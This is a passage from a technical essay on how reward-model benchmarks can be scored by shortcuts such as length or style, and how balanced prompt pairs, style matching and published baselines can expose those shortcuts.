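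*Personalized RewardBench* shows how comparing only the responses can miss this kind of cue. Its paired responses share much of their vocabulary, but the chosen ones overlap with the grading criteria 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as the rejected ones do. This may be harmless, since a response that meets a criterion tends to use its words. Overlap with a prompt may be harmless too, because an answer that stays on topic repeats some of the question.

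### Duller reasons for a score of 50%

Some baselines miss cues that are present in the responses. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 common refusal phrases on 200 responses from 32 models. The list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 106 compliant responses. If its errors on the two responses in a pair are independent, it would score about 76% on pairs where the refusal is always preferred to the compliant response. GPT-4o, given the same task without examples, caught 84 of the 94 refusals and would score about 94%.

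The benchmark may also be too small. A score of 50% on 100 pairs is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 60%, and a trained baseline needs enough pairs to learn from. If its accuracy is still rising as the training set grows, it is too early to rule out artifacts. Another check is to plant a cue, for instance by adding a stock phrase to a third of the chosen responses, and see whether the baseline finds it. If it doesn't, its chance score on the original pairs is weak evidence that they contain no artifacts.

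Pooling pairs can hide a real cue if it favors the right response in some pairs and the wrong one in others. Zephyr 7B Gemma, a chat model that Lambert and colleagues tested as a reward model, has a published Safety score of 52.9% (58% if its subset scores are weighted by size). It scored 92.4% on XSTest's harmless prompts but 25.0% on the dangerous requests, so it mostly preferred compliance whatever the request. A prompt-free baseline can have an equally strong preference and still average near chance.

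Reporting each subset separately reveals opposite cues that cancel in the overall score, though small subsets produce false alarms. A single test can cover all the subsets without this cancellation. For each subset, it subtracts half the number of pairs from the number correct, divides by the standard deviation expected from guessing, and squares the result. Under guessing, the sum of the squares approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per subset. For example, a baseline that gets 34 of 50 pairs right in one subset and 16 of 50 in another scores exactly 50% overall. Each subset contributes 6.48 to the sum, and guessing would produce a total of 12.96 or more only about 0.15% of the time.

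### Baselines that see a little of the prompt

Feng and colleagues' first dataset is a reason to also run a baseline on the prompt alone. For preference pairs, this mainly checks for errors in the data file. A prompt-only model can't beat chance when the responses are in random order, so a higher score means the order depends on the prompt. For example, if the file always lists the refusal first, a prompt-only model could answer correctly by picking the first response for dangerous prompts and the second for harmless ones.

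Finding cues that depend on both the prompt and the response takes a simple baseline that uses both. A word-overlap baseline counts the words that each response shares with the prompt, leaving out common ones such as "the", and picks the response with the higher count. The result can depend on what the count is divided by. Suppose the prompt has 15 distinct words, a 300-word response repeats 12 of them, and a 100-word response repeats 8. Dividing by the length of the response favours the short one (8% against 4%), while dividing by the number of words in the prompt favours the long one (80% against 53%). Either version can end up selecting by length, so the tester should put the overlap score into a regression with length and compare that with length alone.

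A prompt-category baseline handles the refusal example. Adding the category to the earlier logistic regression as one more feature would do nothing, because both responses have the same category and the difference between them is zero. The weights themselves have to depend on the category c:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(w_c · (f(y₁) − f(y₂))).

With a single feature that marks refusals, the regression can learn a positive weight for dangerous prompts and a negative one for harmless prompts. The prompt categories can come from the benchmark's own subsets, a keyword list or a small classifier. This baseline could use the strongest refusal pattern that Ravuru and Srivastava found in RewardBench 2, in which the response to a request for personal information contains a refusal phrase.

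What a high score means depends on how the categories are assigned. If a keyword list is enough to get one, the pairs hardly test whether a model can recognise danger. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a small classifier reading only the prompt reached an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 85.56 out of 100 on XSTest. Combined with a good refusal detector, such a classifier would presumably get most XSTest pairs right. That would be less worrying than a keyword list succeeding, because the pairs mostly test whether a model can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, but it would still show that they barely test the quality of the answer.

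With enough categories and features, this baseline becomes a full-input model, and beating chance no longer indicates artifacts. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every trick a model might use. The tester should therefore choose a few crude categories and features before looking at the scores, and treat a failure to beat chance as evidence about only those categories and features.

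## How can test pairs be built so that the prompt is needed?

The most reliable way is to pair the same two responses with two different prompts, so that each response is the better answer to one of them. The correct label then can't be determined from the responses alone. Other methods, such as matching responses by length, take less work, but each removes only the cue it targets.

### Two responses under two prompts

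In the invented example about Australian cities, the Canberra answer is better under "What is the capital of Australia?" and the Sydney answer is better under "Which city hosted the 2000 Olympics?" Let a and b be these two responses, and let s be any prompt-free score that gives them different values.

- If s(a) > s(b), the baseline picks a under both prompts, which is right for the first and wrong for the second.
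- If s(b) > s(a), it picks b under both prompts, which is wrong for the first and right for the second.

The baseline therefore gets one of the two items right, and scores exactly 50% on a benchmark built entirely this way. This holds regardless of its size, its training, or any cues in the responses. Ties don't change the result if they count as half right. A model that reads both responses together also averages 50% if their order is random.

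Test pairs can be built as two items that contain the same responses, a and b, but have different prompts that reverse which response is preferred. A response-only model scores 50% on these items, and so does a reward model of the form c(x) + s(y), because c(x) cancels within each pair. A model can only beat 50% if the prompt changes the gap between its two scores. Testers who train a baseline by cross-validation need to keep both items in the same fold. Otherwise, a classifier that has learned from one item that a beats b will get the other item wrong, and its score will fall below 50% because of how the data was split.

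Accuracy on balanced items also shows how much more often a model changes its ranking correctly than incorrectly. Let B be the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly under both prompts, and W the share that it ranks wrongly under both. Its accuracy is 1/2 + (B − W)/2, so a score of 70% means that B exceeds W by 40 percentage points. For a prompt-free baseline, B and W are both zero because it ranks each pair the same way under both prompts.

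The same argument applies to four prompts and four responses, where each response is the right choice for one prompt. A prompt-free baseline picks the same response every time, so it is right for one prompt in four and scores 25%. If the tester instead compares the right response with each of the others separately, each pair of responses appears twice with opposite labels, and the baseline scores 50%.

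*RewardBench 2* also sets chance at 25% in most subsets to leave more room for improvement, but a prompt-free baseline can score above chance. In the Focus subset, the rejected responses come from three rewritten versions of the original prompt. Scoring all four responses against each of the four prompts would limit the length rule to exactly 25% accuracy without requiring new responses. Someone would first have to check that each response is the best of the four for its own prompt.

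### Contexts that reverse the preference

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents more than 20,000 preference examples written by GPT-4 Turbo. Each prompt has two responses and two contexts, and each context favours a different response. A context is either a short criterion or a description of the user's situation. For a prompt asking for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one response wins when the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the other wins when it is the effect on the food industry.

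When Pitis and colleagues withheld the context but kept the prompt, nine models scored between 49.4% and 52.3%. With the criterion as context, they scored between 67.9% and 98.5%. The highest score came from a reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data. Without the context, scoring both items of every pair should have given exactly 50%, so the small deviations probably come from ties or from scoring only one context per pair.

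Preference Bench, an earlier dataset, supplies a criterion for every pair but doesn't reverse the preference. The same nine models scored 80.0% to 95.0% on it without the criterion and 81.1% to 95.1% with it. A pair can therefore come with a context that isn't needed to pick the right response.

The balanced examples are easy once the context is known, because Pitis and colleagues favoured clear-cut cases to avoid invalid labels. In the pizza example, the right response also repeats words from the criterion, and balancing does not remove this shortcut.

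*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) applies the design to assistants that remember what a user likes. One user drinks only hand-poured coffee and asks what to order. The right recommendation is the pour-over if the user has enough credit, and the house drip if the credit covers only the self-serve urn. The request and the four candidate replies are the same in both situations. A model that always follows the preference scores zero on the main measure, as does one that never follows it. Eight models chose suitable replies in both situations for 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. *PairPref* also filters its items against an existing model, which is another way to remove cues.

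### Prompts written to fit the responses

*RMGAP* applies the four-way design to reward models. A language model writes four responses to an ordinary prompt that differ widely in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then reads all four and writes a new prompt for each, chosen so that the response should be the best of the four for that prompt. Two paraphrases of each new prompt bring the total to twelve per set of responses. The benchmark has 1,097 sets and 13,164 prompts.

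A model gets credit on a four-way choice only if the target response outscores all three others, so the 25% result applies, as does the 50% result for pair accuracy. *RMGAP* also measures how often a model ranks the four responses in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt.

| Model | Pair accuracy (%) | Best of four (%) | Same ranking under all three wordings (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
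| Any prompt-free baseline without ties | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Random scores | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging each response as good or not | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |

By the formula above, the Skywork model's 70.0% means it ranked two responses correctly under both of their prompts at least 40% of the time. It clearly uses the prompt, but often not enough to change its ranking. Each of the 24 model configurations kept the same ranking under all three wordings at most 60.4% of the time, so all of them reacted to wording even when the request was the same. The tests did not include the strongest proprietary models, which may do better.

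The scoring counts ties as errors, which matters for language models that grade responses with whole numbers from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 30.0% pair accuracy when it graded this way. If it was right on half the pairs it didn't tie, it tied 40% of all pairs.

A more serious weakness is that a prompt written from a response may describe the response's style. *RMGAP* tells the prompt writer not to name style traits, but they still appear in its worked example, a question about armed robbery. The prompt for one of the two highly formal responses includes "a precise, objective definition", while the prompts for the two casual ones include "a conversational tone" and "no legal jargon". A model can match such words to a style without judging how good the answer is.

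A simple baseline could measure this by picking the shortest response when the prompt contains words like "brief" and the longest when it contains words like "detailed". *RMGAP* does not report such a baseline. Also, because the responses were written for the original prompt, the target may only be the closest fit. In the armed robbery example, one prompt is about offenders' typical methods and society's reasons for harsh penalties, but the target response barely covers either.

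### Small errors in three styles

RM-Bench makes the right and wrong responses nearly identical and then varies their presentation. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition and the wrong one says quantum entanglement, with every other word the same. One reward model scored the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong one.

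Every response in the benchmark comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. Pairing each version of the chosen response with each version of the rejected one gives nine combinations. The chosen response has the more elaborate style in the three "Easy" combinations, the rejected response has it in the three "Hard" ones, and the styles match in the three "Normal" ones.

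Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a content score and a style bonus. Let m be the chosen response's lead in content score and d the difference in bonus between two styles. The model is right if m + d is positive when the chosen response has the favoured style, and if m − d is positive when the styles are swapped. If d is larger than m in absolute value, the model is right in exactly one of these two cases. A model that uses only style therefore averages 50% over all nine combinations, getting all the Easy ones right, none of the Hard ones and half of the Normal ones.

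The average gives no credit for a style preference, but it can hide one:

| Model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
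| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

In 2024, the Skywork model had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested but scored below chance on Hard. SOLAR, a chat model that Liu and colleagues tested as a reward model, did better on Hard than on Easy, so it seems biased toward the plainer style. A leaderboard based on Hard alone would have put SOLAR far ahead of the other top-20 models because it had the opposite bias.

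The Gemma results come from *Patterning in Practice*, which estimates how each training pair affects a reward model's losses on RM-Bench, then reweights the pairs and retrains. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The mean of the two stayed at 65%, though it should have risen towards the model's Normal score of about 70% if the model had simply stopped using style. A version with finer targets raised that mean to 67.3% but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. The gains on RM-Bench are not an independent test, since the method uses that benchmark to compute the weights.

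RM-Bench doesn't make the prompt necessary either, because a response-only classifier that has learned some physics could reject the claim about entanglement without the question. RM-Bench removes style as a useful cue, while the balanced design removes every cue that depends on the responses alone.

### One generator and equal lengths

Having one model write both responses removes differences between models, but not differences caused by the instructions. *Personalized RewardBench* had Gemini 3 Flash write both responses to each question, with instructions to meet a particular user's criteria in the chosen response and avoid them in the rejected one. It then trained classifiers on style alone, one using only the frequencies of 150 function words such as "the" and "of", and the other using features such as length and punctuation. They scored between 61.4% and 65.0%.

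The makers' conclusion that style cannot reliably separate the responses is too generous. On questions about arts and entertainment, the function-word classifier scored 65.0% and the best reward model 72.4%, so function words alone achieved two thirds of the best model's gain over chance. The classifier's test set there had only about 150 pairs, so its score is uncertain by several points.

A cleaner method is to sample one model repeatedly under identical instructions and label the responses with an outside check. For RM-Bench's code pairs, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and Liu and colleagues used unit tests to pick one program that passed and one that failed. Only 228 of 984 prompts yielded both and could be used. RewardBench 2 used a similar method for Precise IF, the subset where Ravuru and Srivastava found no significant surface pattern.

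Length can be balanced even after the pairs are built. Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 60% of pairs. Randomly dropping pairs from that group until the split is even would keep 80% of all pairs. The alternative is to keep every pair, compute accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter, and average the two. A rule that always picks the longer response gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other, so it scores 50%. If a model is about equally accurate on both groups, this average is as precise as ordinary accuracy on 96% of the pairs.

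Reweighting can change which model looks better. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF, the ordinary reward model narrowly beat the length-corrected one overall. When the two groups are given equal weight, the corrected model leads, 69.7% to 68.8%.

If pairs are matched only on the direction of the length difference, a rule that uses the size of the difference can still beat chance when longer responses win at large differences and lose at small ones. The tester should therefore match within bands of length difference, as Singhal and colleagues did when balancing their training data.

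### What to publish beside a score

A benchmark's makers can run the baselines once and publish the results with the data, which spares every later user from repeating the work. The most useful figures to set beside each reward model's accuracy are:

- the accuracy of the length rule and of a cross-validated response-only classifier, with confidence intervals
- the accuracy of a full-input model of the same size as the classifier
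- each reward model's accuracy on the pairs that the classifier gets right and on those it gets wrong
- for balanced items, how often the model is right under every prompt that shares the same responses

In the main results of *Personalized RewardBench*, reward models saw the question but not the user's profile, and the best reached 75.9% accuracy. The paper attributes their above-chance accuracy partly to the overlap between personal criteria and generally good advice. A language model that also saw the user's criteria scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. Without that comparison, a reader could not tell whether 75.9% was close to the limit.

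Labelling errors are more common in the hard subset than in the full benchmark. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and the classifier agrees with the true label 80% of the time, whether or not the published label is correct. It will disagree with the published label on 23% of the pairs, and about one in six of those pairs will be mislabelled. A perfect judge would then score only about 83% on the hard subset. People should recheck the labels there before treating a low score as a failure of the reward model.

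### What balanced and matched pairs leave out

Matching responses on one feature can leave differences in others. In RM-Bench's Normal combinations, the chosen and rejected chat responses are supposed to match in style, but the rejected ones are longer in both detailed styles. In the detailed plain-text style, rejected responses average 406 tokens and chosen ones 351. Picking the shorter response might therefore beat chance on those pairs.

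The balanced design removes all such cues. Because each response must be the right choice for some prompt, the design also excludes responses that are bad under every prompt, such as a proof with a false step or a program that won't run. A reward model could score perfectly on such a benchmark and still rate false arithmetic highly. *RMGAP* checks that its mathematics and code responses are correct, which leaves only style and fit to judge. Balanced pairs are therefore best scored separately from ordinary pairs that include plain mistakes.

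Carefully matched pairs may also differ from the responses that a reward model scores in use, where one language model produces many answers that vary in length, style and correctness at once. Liu and colleagues tested whether RM-Bench scores predict how well language models perform after training with the reward models. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. Both correlations come from only four reward models and, judging by the p-values, about a dozen data points. That is too few to show that one benchmark predicts better than the other.

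*Personalized RewardBench* reports that it is more closely linked to downstream results than earlier benchmarks of personal preference are. However, of the six reward models it compared, InternLM2 1.8B had the lowest accuracy on the pairs (about 54%) but was second best at selecting answers that met users' criteria. *RMGAP* leaves this kind of test to future work.
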